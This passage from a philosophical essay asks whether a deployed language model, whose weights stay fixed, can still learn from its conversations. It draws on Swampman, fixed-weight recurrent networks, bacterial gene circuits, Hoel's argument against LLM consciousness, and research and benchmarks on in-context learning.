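However, developers usually save the trained weights in a file and load it onto the machines that serve the public, so every instance that people use is a copy. If copies only inherit what the original learned, no instance that anyone has talked to learned anything in training.

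A copied model only partly meets Dretske's demand that an individual's own history explain its wiring. Dretske's rat went through the training itself, and what its inner state indicated explained the wiring that resulted. The errors that shaped the original model's weights also explain why the copy answers "Paris". What the training texts were about therefore helps to explain the copy's wiring, which is more than Dretske would allow for an instinct, but the errors occurred before the copy existed.

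The copy may seem to be in the same position as Swampman, a character the philosopher Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica goes home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it could recognise his friends or mean anything by its words, since it had never met them or learned a language. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, distinguishes the personal history that Swampman lacks from the evolutionary history it also lacks. Davidson was concerned with the first and Millikan mainly with the second, though she holds that thoughts need both to refer to anything.

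A copied model resembles its original because it was copied, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* stresses that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson. Swampman's counterpart would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. For Llama-3-70B, about 1.12 trillion bits would have to match by chance. This network would also answer "Paris", but France would not be among the causes of its answer, as it is for the copied network through the texts and the training. Similarly, Millikan says that a man's wife is part of the cause of his tendency to think of her. She would also be part of the cause of that tendency in a machine-made copy of him.

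The reasons for denying that Swampman has thoughts are therefore much weaker when applied to a copied model. But this doesn't show that the copy itself learned anything. Davidson thought Swampman just needed time to build a history of its own, and a copied model can start building one only in its conversations.

Some philosophers think that history matters less than this. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, imagines a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. He argues that we would still explain this person's actions by citing reasons, so such explanations cannot be about how someone learned. Dretske distrusted intuitions of this kind. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a replica of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move. The gauge isn't failing at anything,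 because nobody designed it to do anything, even though we may be inclined to call it broken. If Ludwig is right, a new copy could act for reasons at once. His example therefore counts against requiring lifetime learning, but it does not help the copy to meet that requirement, because the copy would not have learned its reasons from its own experience.

The copy can be said to have learned if a life can branch. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a view on which one mind can be present in many conversations at once, and they illustrate it with the television series *Pantheon*. An engineer called Chanda is digitally uploaded, and his captors run many copies of him in parallel, wiping their memories every day. Each copy has his skills and knows nothing of the others. It seems right to say that they can all do engineering because Chanda learned it, and that each of them is in some sense Chanda. By the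 same reasoning, training could be the early part of a model's life, shared by all its instances, and each conversation a separate branch. The instance that answers "Paris" would then have learned that answer earlier in its own life.

The difficulty is that the branches are cut off from one another. If two users give incompatible accounts of a recent event, a single mind may end up believing both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. One could instead treat the instances as separate individuals with a common past. This fits the point in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate subjects. Either way, training counts as part of each instance's life only if one stretch of experience can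 belong to many later lives.

### Lives that branch in nature

The question of whose lifetime counts also arises for bacteria, because they divide. When an *E. coli* cell splits in two, neither daughter is clearly the mother. Both inherit proteins that can prepare them for lactose, even if only the mother encountered it, as in Lambert and Kussell's experiment. The daughters could be considered new cells that benefit from the mother's exposure, or the mother's life could be said to continue in both of them.

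Daughter cells, though, split the mother's contents between them. If they made no more of a protein, each cell would have half the original amount after one division and a sixteenth after four. Copying a file of weights dilutes nothing and leaves the original intact. A conversation that forks, as when a user returns to an earlier message and continues differently, is a closer parallel to cell division. Both branches contain everything up to the fork, including the news about Turin, so neither has a better claim to be the conversation she told it to.

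Pando also differs from a language model in that its roots can carry water and sugars between trees, so what happens to one tree can affect its neighbours. A language model's conversations all use the same frozen weights, but none of them changes those weights, so one conversation cannot affect another through them.

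## Can a system learn while its weights stay fixed?

If an instance of a language model learns anything, it must do so through changes in its state. Around 1990, researchers showed mathematically that changes in state can substitute for changes in weights, which settles part of the question. But the result raises another problem, because many things have a state that depends on their past, including some that nobody would call learners.

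### One learner, described twice

Any system that runs in steps follows a rule of the form

next state = *f*(state, input)

where *f* stays the same from step to step. Take a system that estimates some quantity by moving its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new observation. It starts at 0, and the observation is 1 three times in a row. The estimate goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 (a fifth of the remaining 0.8 is 0.16), then to 0.488.

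These numbers could describe a changing weight. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and always receives an input of 1, so that its output is simply *w*. A training program compares the output with the observation *x* and applies gradient descent to the squared error, with η set to 0.1. The update works out as

*w* ← *w* + 0.2(*x* − *w*)

and the weight goes 0, 0.2, 0.36, 0.488.

They could equally describe a changing activation. Suppose a unit receives its own previous activation *a* through a connection with a weight of 0.8, and the observation through a connection with a weight of 0.2. Then

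*a* ← 0.8*a* + 0.2*x*

and the activation goes 0, 0.2, 0.36, 0.488, while both weights stay frozen. The second formula is the first one rearranged. Someone who saw only the estimates could not tell whether a weight or an activation was changing.

We can describe a network of any size in the same way, by including all its weights in the state and treating the training program as *f*. Gradient descent is a fixed rule, and training changes only the numbers that the rule acts on. So anyone who objects that a frozen network "just applies a fixed rule" to a growing record of its past has to explain why the objection does not also apply to training.

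However, a network that learns with frozen weights usually has to be larger than its ordinary equivalent, because it needs extra units to use a weight that has been moved into the activations. An ordinary unit multiplies an activation by a weight. If the weight has become an activation, the network has to multiply two activations, which ordinary units cannot do directly, though a small group of them can approximate the product. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (Younger and Redd, 2010) reports one such group that needed 13 units and 30 connections for a single multiplication.

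In *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990), Cotter and Conwell proved that most of the networks then in use, together with their learning algorithms, can be converted into networks with fixed weights. They demonstrated this on a network that learned by back-propagation, and concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any change in its connections. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), they generalised the result to an equivalence between learning algorithms and systems of equations whose coefficients never change. *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) proves that such networks can also recognise signals that vary over time, despite noise and an unknown parameter.

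In the 1990 theorem, the converted network must be recurrent, because without feedback it would have nowhere to store what it learned. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. It does not provide the weights or imply that any particular frozen network, such as a language model, can learn.

### Networks that learn with frozen weights

Several groups have since found suitable weights. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, designed networks in which loops of activity store what the network learns, much as short-term memory is thought to work, while the weights encode the method of learning. Younger and Redd later tested such networks on optical equipment. Laser beams carried the activations, and the weights were shades of grey that dimmed the beams. Light signals can change far faster than the grey pattern, so it made sense to put the learning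 into the light. One network, with 33 units and 56 connections, could learn any of 14 logical functions of two inputs, such as AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1). In tests at the standard precision, it needed 15 to 21 steps of feedback. Software did the addition, but the weights were physically fixed, and Younger and Redd point out that ordinary 35 mm film could hold them. Light passing through a photographic slide does not change it, so the learning could not take place in the slide.

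Younger and Redd started from a learning algorithm they already had. They broke it into small tasks, trained a small network for each one (or designed it by hand if it was simple enough), and then joined the pieces together by hand. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, let training find the algorithm. At each step their network received two numbers and had to guess the value of an unknown function of them. It also received the correct answer to the previous step, but not to the current one, which it could simply have copied. The functions were quadratic, with six coefficients chosen at random:

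*a x*₁² + *b x*₂² + *c x*₁*x*₂ + *d x*₁ + *e x*₂ + *f*

Gradient descent adjusted the network's 5,373 weights over 128 quadratic functions, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The trained network could approximate a new quadratic function after about 35 examples. In a version with logical functions, the error rose sharply whenever a new function began and fell within a few examples.

Six numbers specify each of these functions, so the state had to carry very little information. The 5,373 weights mostly held a method for working out those numbers from examples. This split between weights and state was hard to achieve. Two simpler kinds of recurrent network failed even on the 14 logical functions, and only long short-term memory, an architecture designed to hold information over many steps, succeeded.

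Other researchers used simulated evolution in place of gradient descent. Blynel's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots* describes a 1994 study in which Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer evolved small recurrent networks that could learn short sequences of binary digits with no change in their connections. They compared the task to a rat choosing left or right at each junction of a maze. Blynel turned this comparison into an experiment by putting a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze with a reward zone at the end of one arm. The robot had five trials with the zone in the same place, and Blynel reset the network's state before each set of five but not between trials within a set. In six of ten evolutionary runs, the best robot achieved a perfect score. It explored until it found the zone on the first trial, then drove straight there on the other four.

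Blynel located the memory in one hidden neuron. By the end of the first trial, its value was −1.27 if the reward was on the left and 2.11 if it was on the right, while the other hidden neurons behaved much the same in both cases. Blynel then set this neuron by hand before the robot had seen anything, in effect giving it a memory of a reward it had never found. The robot turned left whenever the starting value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1.

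In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer used a task closer to animal conditioning, loosely based on experiments with sea slugs. A circuit receives the smell of one of two foods and opens or closes its mouth. After a delay, it receives a positive signal if the response was correct and a negative one if it wasn't. Only one of the foods is edible at a time, and which one changes without warning. A circuit can therefore do well only if it uses the signal to change how it responds to each smell.

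Eight out of ten evolutionary runs with just three neurons succeeded. After each change of environment, the best circuit makes one unavoidable mistake, then responds correctly to both foods. It scored 99.97 per cent on ten-trial sequences, excluding the opening trial and the first trial after a change. When the circuit receives no input, its activity moves towards one of two stable patterns, one for each environment. A negative signal switches it to the other pattern, and the same smell then leads to the opposite action. The connections that produce these patterns never change, and the circuit's current pattern holds what it has learned.

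Phattanasri and colleagues also evolved circuits whose connection weights could change during the task. All their attempts with four or five neurons failed, and only 2 out of 15 with six neurons succeeded. In the best of these, the weights changed about as quickly as the activity did, so they worked more like extra neurons than like a separate memory. The researchers caution that they ran too few experiments to say which design is better in general. In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano found that networks with fixed and changing weights performed about equally well on two other tasks. Blynel later wrote of that comparison that networks with changing weights coped better when he altered the environment after evolution, while fixed ones were easier to evolve for tasks that looked like learning. Changing weights can therefore be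 useful, but these tasks did not require them.

### Fixed circuits in cells

A cell's closest counterpart to weights is the wiring of its gene circuits, meaning which proteins switch which genes on or off, and how strongly. This wiring normally stays the same throughout a bacterium's life, while the amounts of the proteins change from minute to minute. The extra signalling proteins in the phosphate experiment were a memory held in protein amounts rather than in the wiring.

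Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, show with a mathematical model that such a circuit could learn something subtler than a past shortage, namely how variable its surroundings are, which no single measurement could reveal. Their model cell has to match its production of a nutrient to a fluctuating demand. One regulator raises production and builds up during a shortage, while another lowers production and builds up during a surplus. Both otherwise decay slowly. Production depends on the difference between their levels, and the speed of the cell's response depends on their sum. For example, the levels might be 1.1 and 0.1 in a calm period and 3 and 2 in a turbulent one. The difference is 1 in both cases, so average production is the same, but the cell reacts much faster in the turbulent period because the sum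 is 5 instead of 1.2.

With five regulators and two nutrients, the model cell also learned whether the two demands tended to rise and fall together, and it adjusted when the pattern changed. The numbers describing how each regulator affects production stayed constant throughout. Landmann and colleagues contrast this with a common, simpler circuit in which a nutrient blocks its own production. That circuit keeps supply close to demand, but it always responds at the same speed regardless of its history, and they present it as a system that does not learn. The model shows that bacteria could learn this way with parts they already have, but not that any of them do.

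Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, designed gene circuits for simpler kinds of learning and tested them in simulations. In the habituation circuit, a chemical signal switches on two genes. One produces a glowing protein, which is the response, and the other produces a repressor that reduces it. The glowing protein breaks down a hundred times faster than the repressor. In their example, each pulse of the signal lasts 1 unit of time, and a pulse arrives every 10 units. Between pulses, almost all the glowing protein breaks down, but about 91 per cent of the repressor remains. The repressor therefore builds up, and each flash is dimmer than the last. Small changes to the circuit's wiring make the response grow with repetition, or grow at first and then fade.

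### Does everything with a memory learn?

These results may make learning look too easy. Suppose somebody moves a thermometer from water at 0°C to water at 1°C, and each minute its reading closes a fifth of the remaining gap. It will read 0.2, 0.36, then 0.488. The estimate and the changing weight both followed this same formula, yet nobody would say that the thermometer is learning the temperature. If it isn't, then a change in activations or weights is not enough for learning either.

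Phattanasri and colleagues raise a harder case, in which circuits that Beer had earlier evolved controlled a walking body. Depending on where its legs started, the body could take several steps to settle into a rhythm, and feedback from its senses directly improved its walking with every step. They ask whether this is learning, and suggest that learning may not be a natural category at all. Behaviour might change over many timescales, from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no sharp line between learning and other changes.

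They may be right that there is no sharp line, but there can still be clear cases on either side. Four further conditions seem to separate these cases: the change lasts, it depends on how earlier behaviour turned out, later experience can reverse it, and it carries over to new cases. Three simple systems make a good test of these conditions: a sticky switch that jams in the "on" position the first time anyone presses it, the thermostat that turns a heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and the estimate that went from 0 to 0.488.

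All three systems retain something. The switch stays on permanently, the thermostat's state records which limit the room last crossed, and the estimate stays at 0.488 until another observation arrives. In practice, retention separates weights from activations. If the unit in the example kept running with an input of 0, its activation would fall from 0.488 to about 0.05 in ten steps, whereas a weight doesn't change unless it is trained. But a recurrent network can be built to hold its state, as the circuit with two valleys does.

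Requiring that the change depend on outcomes rules out the switch, which jams whether or not the light was wanted. The thermostat is less clear. Its heater warms the room, and the warmth turns the heater off, so the results of its action affect what it does next. But they never affect its limits, so a thermostat that has kept a room uncomfortable for a year will keep doing so. The estimate passes if the system uses it to predict the next observation, because each correction is then proportional to the prediction error. This condition is too strict as a general requirement, because most biologists would say a sensitive plant has learned when it stops folding its leaves in response to being dropped, even though it was never rewarded for keeping them open.

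Reversibility also rules out the switch and helps distinguish learning from damage. If the observations change from 1 to 0, the estimate falls back to 0.39 and then 0.31. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, Izquierdo and Harvey (2007) made reversal part of the task. Their simulated fixed-weight agents had to associate food with one of two temperatures and relearn the association when it changed. But some learning is very hard to undo. A duckling that has taken a person for its mother may never fully lose that attachment, so reversibility can't be a strict requirement either.

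Transfer is the most informative of the four. The thermostat has none, and neither does a thermometer, since being at one temperature does not improve how either responds to another. The estimate has none either, because it is only a running average, but a small addition would change that. Suppose the system multiplies its estimate by its input, and the three observations were the correct outputs for an input of 1. If the next input is 2, which the system has not received before, it will output 0.976. This is closer to the correct answer of 2 than the 0 it would have given at the start.

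| System | Does the change last? | Does it depend on outcomes? | Is it reversible? | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky switch | Yes, permanently | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, while the room stays between the limits | Partly; outcomes switch the heater but never alter the limits | Yes | No |
| Running estimate | Yes, until the next observation | Yes, if it serves as a prediction | Yes | Only if the system applies it to other inputs |
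| Three-neuron circuit of Phattanasri and colleagues | Yes, between trials | Yes | Yes | Yes; a mistake with one food corrects the response to the other |

A sceptic could still say that evolution gave the three-neuron circuit two complete sets of responses and that experience only selects one. Phattanasri and colleagues respond by asking how many sets would be enough to count as learning. Three foods, each either edible or not, would give eight sets, and many textbook examples of conditioning involve no more than that. The network that learned quadratic functions is a better answer to the sceptic. The six coefficients of each function could take any values within a range, so the network could not have had a ready-made response for every function.

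None of the four conditions refers to weights. A weight that changed at its first input and then never changed again would fail most of them, as the switch does, while the three-neuron circuit meets them all with its weights frozen. The effect of the user's remark about Turin also meets most of the conditions. It lasts through the conversation, a correction from the user could reverse it, and it carries over to a question about airports. It did not depend on any outcome, but neither does habituation.

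### Hoel's argument

Erik Hoel makes the most developed case against counting such changes as learning, which he first published in December 2025. The revised version, *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026), is about consciousness, and learning is only a step in its argument. Hoel requires a theory of consciousness to be testable. He argues that an enormous lookup table could in principle replace a language model by giving the same output for every input. Their identical behaviour counts against a theory that says only the model is conscious, while a theory that says both are conscious merely restates the behaviour. He suggests that humans escape this argument because they learn continually and no fixed table can replace a system that keeps changing.

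Hoel calls a system static, meaning that it does not learn, if the same input given at different times cannot produce different outputs, leaving aside randomness and any internal changes that the inputs did not cause. A lookup table is static, and he argues that a deployed language model is too. The model receives the whole conversation again with each new message *x*, so its real input is the pair (*x*, history). Given the same pair on Monday and on Friday, it will assign the same probabilities to its next word. Hoel concludes that language models only "mimic learning via external memory", and he explicitly applies this to in-context learning. A person, by contrast, can add a remark to a conversation without first rereading all of it.

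This is a stronger argument than just saying that the weights don't change. It explains why someone might accept that a robot learned its way around a maze but deny that a chatbot learned about Turin, because the robot stored its past itself, whereas software has to supply the chatbot's past again every time. Hoel's paper also leaves room for learning without changes in weights. He says that any true replacement for a learning system must itself learn, "via things like changes to internal memory", or else rely on something outside it. His distinction here depends on whether the memory is internal.

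Some of Hoel's critics dispute his conclusion about consciousness but not this step. The blogger jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that Hoel assumes two views to be false: that consciousness is only its role in causing behaviour, and that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Hoel replied that both views are extreme and would themselves imply that language models are not conscious. This disagreement does not affect whether a system can learn while its weights stay fixed.

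The blogger julianrdcosta calculates in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that a lookup table equivalent to Pythia 12b, a small language model with a context window of 2,048 tokens, would take up about 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, far more than a galaxy full of data centres could store. Hoel answered this objection by saying that a thought experiment does not have to be buildable, which seems fair as a reply about testing theories. But the size of the table also shows how different it is from the model. The table contains a separate answer for every possible conversation, including every city to which a sister could move, so it uses what the user said only to find the right entry. A model that fits on a laptop cannot store all those answers, so it has to work out a new answer from the conversation history, which is much closer to what people mean by learning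 from that history.

### Is the memory inside the system?

Hoel's argument turns on treating the history as part of the input, but that treatment proves less than it seems to. The estimate in the first example gives three different outputs, 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, for the same input of 1, so by his definition it is not static. One can also write the last of these outputs as a fixed function of all the inputs so far:

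0.2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 0.488

The same three observations from the same starting point always give 0.488. This is also true when the changing number is a weight. Every learner that follows definite rules, including a network in the middle of training, is a fixed function of its starting point and its complete history. Describing a system this way is therefore no evidence that it doesn't learn. Hoel's case has to rest on the physical fact that chat software supplies the history again, while nobody does this for a brain.

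One reply is that the software often doesn't need to. Parker (2026), in *The Proximity Argument Has a Gap*, an essay credited jointly to its human author and the AI model Claude, points out that the key-value cache holds a record of the conversation and changes as the conversation continues. The essay also says Hoel defines learning as a change of weights, which is unfair to the passage about internal memory. But that passage strengthens the point about the cache. If changes to internal memory can be learning, and the cache is internal memory, then an instance with a cache meets Hoel's own description.

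Hoel could answer that the cache is only a convenience, because the software can delete it and rebuild it from the transcript. The software can do that, but suppose two servers run the same model in the same conversation. One keeps its cache between messages and processes only the new words, while the other deletes the cache and rereads everything. Apart from the effects of rounding, they produce the same replies. If only the first server is learning, then a system that learns and one that mimics learning can behave identically. Hoel can accept that, since he cares about what goes on inside a system. Someone who uses the lifetime-learning criterion would find it harder to accept, because that criterion concerns changes in behaviour and the experience that caused them.

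Hoel also considers a stricter standard, which he calls "mortal learning", in which the changes that experience causes cannot be separated into reading from and writing to a memory. A cache would fail this test, and so would the weights of any network on an ordinary computer, because a training program reads them from memory and writes them back. If he adopted this standard, updating a language model's weights during use would not count as learning either.

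Recurrent networks are a more serious problem for extending Hoel's argument to frozen weights in general. The three-neuron circuit never receives a transcript. It receives a smell and later a signal, and the same smell produces different actions at different times because of what happened in between. By Hoel's definition the circuit is not static, although its weights never change. Hoel writes of "static" recurrent networks and says that they can be unfolded into networks without feedback. But an unfolded network has to receive the earlier inputs along with the current one, and he also says that adding the history to the input spoils a substitution for a learning system. His argument therefore shows at most that certain language models fail to learn because of how they access their past, not that freezing a network's weights stops it from learning. Even among language models the result would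 vary, since some, like Qwen3.6-27B, are partly recurrent.

The remaining reply is that the answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the function that the weights define, the conversation is part of its input. The same input then always gives the same probabilities, and Hoel is right that nothing has been learned. If the system also includes the cache and the software that keeps the transcript, its input is just the latest message. This larger system is not static, because it answers "Which airport should I fly to?" differently after the user mentions Turin.

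A defender of frozen networks has to limit what counts as part of the system, because a wide enough boundary would turn almost anything into a learner. It would be strange to say that a pocket calculator starts learning when its owner keeps a list of past results and types them in again when needed. The owner decides which results matter and what to do with them. Chat software, by contrast, resends the whole transcript, and the network determines which parts affect the reply. That is a reason to count the stored conversation as part of the system, but not the owner's list as part of the calculator. The difference is a matter of degree, and the case for including the conversation would be weaker if the software selected or summarised the history.

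Choosing which individual is supposed to learn further restricts where the system's boundary can be drawn. If the individual is a conversation, the system includes the conversation's history, and if it is a running instance, the system includes its cache. Hoel's description fits only the function alone, which has no history of its own.

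## What do language models learn from their context?

Cotter and Conwell proved that frozen networks can learn, but their theorem doesn't establish whether language models do. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave better answers when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Researchers have since traced how small transformers do this and measured how much large ones learn from the prompt. Some of the improvement is little more than copying, and some comes from recognising a task the model already knew. The most important cases for the lifetime-learning criterion are those in which a model works out a rule that was new to it.

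### Copying what came next

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which compares queries with keys separately. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described how two heads can work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions a character called Vorel Tannick, and the word "Vorel" appears again several pages later.

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so the entry for "Tannick" records that "Vorel" came just before.
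2. At the second "Vorel", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches any token that came after a "Vorel".
3. The best match is "Tannick". The head copies its value forward, which makes "Tannick" a likely next word.

The later head is called an induction head. The weights contain a procedure for finding what followed the same token last time, but the name it predicts comes from the context. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) asked networks to continue strings from artificial languages after seeing only sample strings, and found heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one. Such heads can pick up which symbols tend to follow which in a language that no one has used before.

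Facts in the context can conflict with facts in the weights. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), a model was given a sentence saying that someone called Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg. When asked where Cxx1h lives, it gave Kjheergg a probability of almost 100 per cent. A second version had been trained to place Cxx1h in a different invented city, Kxxh. Given the same sentence, it gave Kxxh a probability of about 64 per cent and Kjheergg 16 per cent.

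### Gradient descent in the activations

Attention can also do more than copy. Suppose a prompt gives two examples of a hidden rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the output for 3. The rule is to double the input. A program could look for it by gradient descent, using a model with one weight, *y* = *Wx*, that starts at *W* = 0. With *N* examples, one step changes the weight by

Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σᵢ (*W xᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *xᵢ*

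If η is 0.2, the change is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the model now predicts 3 for an input of 3. That is closer to the right answer, 6, than its original prediction of 0, and further steps would give 4.5, then 5.25, and so on.

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without storing *W* anywhere. It uses each example's input as a key, each example's output as a value, and the new input as the query. It multiplies the query by each key and uses the results to weight the values:

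0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 3

This is the same sum in a different order. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved the general result for inputs that are lists of numbers. They used linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns the comparisons into proportions adding up to 1. They then trained a single linear attention layer on an endless supply of random linear problems, usually with ten examples each, to see whether training would produce the same solution. The layer's predictions matched those of one gradient-descent step almost perfectly. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error, meaning how quickly its slope changes.

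Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent is the right description. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account at every step. In the doubling example, such a method could go straight to *W* = 2. Either way, the network infers an unfamiliar function from examples while its weights stay fixed, so the disagreement hardly affects whether it meets the lifetime-learning criterion. A greater worry is that these networks were trained only on small mathematical problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only part of what happens in full transformers.

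### A weight change that never takes place

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a more general claim. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its result to an ordinary feedforward network. Let *W* be the first set of weights in that network, *a* the result that attention would pass on for the newest token without the context, and *a* + δ the result with it. Then the context has exactly the same effect as removing it and changing the weights by

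Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

For example, a unit might have weights of 1 and 2. Without the context, its inputs are 1 and 0, so their weighted sum is 1. The context changes the second input to 1, which raises the sum to 3. Raising the first weight from 1 to 3 would give the same sum without the context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every token position and to later layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to newer designs such as Google's Gemma.

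This does not settle the complaint that nothing is learned because no weights change. The hardware never computes the new weights. Each token also needs a different change, so no single set of weights exactly replaces the context. Dherin and colleagues found one fixed change that came close, but only in a one-layer transformer trained on linear problems. Their formula also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network given gibberish therefore undergoes an "implicit" weight change too, although it has learned nothing.

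Their comparison with real training is better evidence. They gave a trained transformer a series of examples, then used gradient descent to train its feedforward weights on the same examples. The implicit and actual weight changes reduced the error similarly and pointed in similar directions. The problems were again linear, so this is better evidence for von Oswald's result than for what happens in a conversation with a chatbot.

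### Recognising a task or acquiring one

Examples can help a model without teaching it how to do anything. Suppose a prompt says "cat → gatto" and then "dog →". A model that already knows Italian only has to work out that it should translate into Italian. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats in-context learning as an inference of this kind:

*P*(task | examples) ∝ *P*(examples | task) × *P*(task)

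A model might initially give a probability of 0.7 that a text is in Spanish and 0.3 that it is in Italian. If it then reads "gatto", which has a probability of 0.01 under Spanish and 0.9 under Italian, the probability of Italian rises to about 97 per cent. The model's behaviour changes because of what it has read, but its knowledge of Italian was already in its weights. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that when pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, models can identify the right one efficiently. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

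*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* made this view popular in 2022. Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, which meant that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell, so the models could hardly have learned the task itself from the examples. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and what format to use.

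However, random labels contain no new rule to learn, so it is reasonable for a model to ignore them and rely on its training. Flipped labels are a better test because they are all wrong in a consistent way. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flipped the labels in several tasks, for instance by replacing "hate" with "non-hate", and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the new scheme. All the models learned the flipped tasks that depended on understanding the given text, including some models with little more than a billion weights. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that a model did very poorly when asked to answer "No" if a series of steps returned to the starting point and "Yes" if it didn't. Training the weights on the flipped examples worked much better. Context can therefore override what a model learned in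 training, but not reliably.

The two processes also seem partly separate inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies some attention heads that recognise the task and others that use the labels to learn which answer to give.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found that a GPT-2 model given unfamiliar mathematical functions used the kinds of function it had learned in pretraining and adjusted them to fit the examples. A sceptic can therefore still say that models only choose among rules they already have. This is a real limit, but animals have similar ones. Rats easily learn to avoid a taste that came before an illness, but are much worse at connecting an illness with a light or a sound. Every learner can find only certain rules, so a limited range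 does not show that a system isn't learning. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorised training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

### De Wynter's test

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) reports the largest direct test, in which four models did nine tasks with up to 100 examples in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE each made 1.89 million predictions. The data were strings, graphs and mazes instead of ordinary language, so that the models would have to rely on the examples. De Wynter also mislabelled 5 per cent of the items, so a model that had learned a task could score at most about 95 per cent.

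The table gives the models' average score on each task with the best combination of prompt and number of examples. It also gives the best score of a conventional learning program where de Wynter tested one.

| Task | Language models | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check that a path visits every point of a graph once | 89% | – |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |
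| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check moves that join two parts of a path through a maze | 77% | – |
| Check a series of changes to a stack of symbols | 73% | 72% |
| Check a full path through a maze | 63% | – |
| Decide whether one string is another one reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | – |

All the tasks but the last are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50 per cent on them. The conventional programs had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it looks.

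Accuracy generally rose with more examples and was highest with 50 to 100. When the prompt gave examples without explaining the task, the average score for joining two parts of a maze path rose from 9 per cent with 2 examples to 77 per cent with 100. Part of that rise came from better formatting, because with 2 examples the models often gave answers that the scoring program could not read. When De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low, but with enough examples it came close to that of normal prompts. The models must therefore have got much of what they needed from the examples.

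Other results suggest that their learning was shallow. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Scores on closely related tasks differed by up to 31 points. GPT-4o also did at least as well when every example had the answer "no" as when the answers were mixed, which is surprising if it was learning what distinguishes the two answers. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but is not robust.

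This conclusion depends on a strict definition, under which a learner must keep its error low even on data distributed differently from its examples. In the usual version of the theory, the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Animals often fail the stricter test too. For example, a pigeon trained to peck at one colour pecks less as the colour changes. The models tested are also old, and the study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still be brittle. The results give good reason to doubt that in-context learning generalises widely, but they are only weak evidence that it isn't learning.

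### New rules and an unfamiliar game

Newer tests use material closer to what people have to learn at work. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of an invented programming language. Without the context, a model solved under 1 per cent of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

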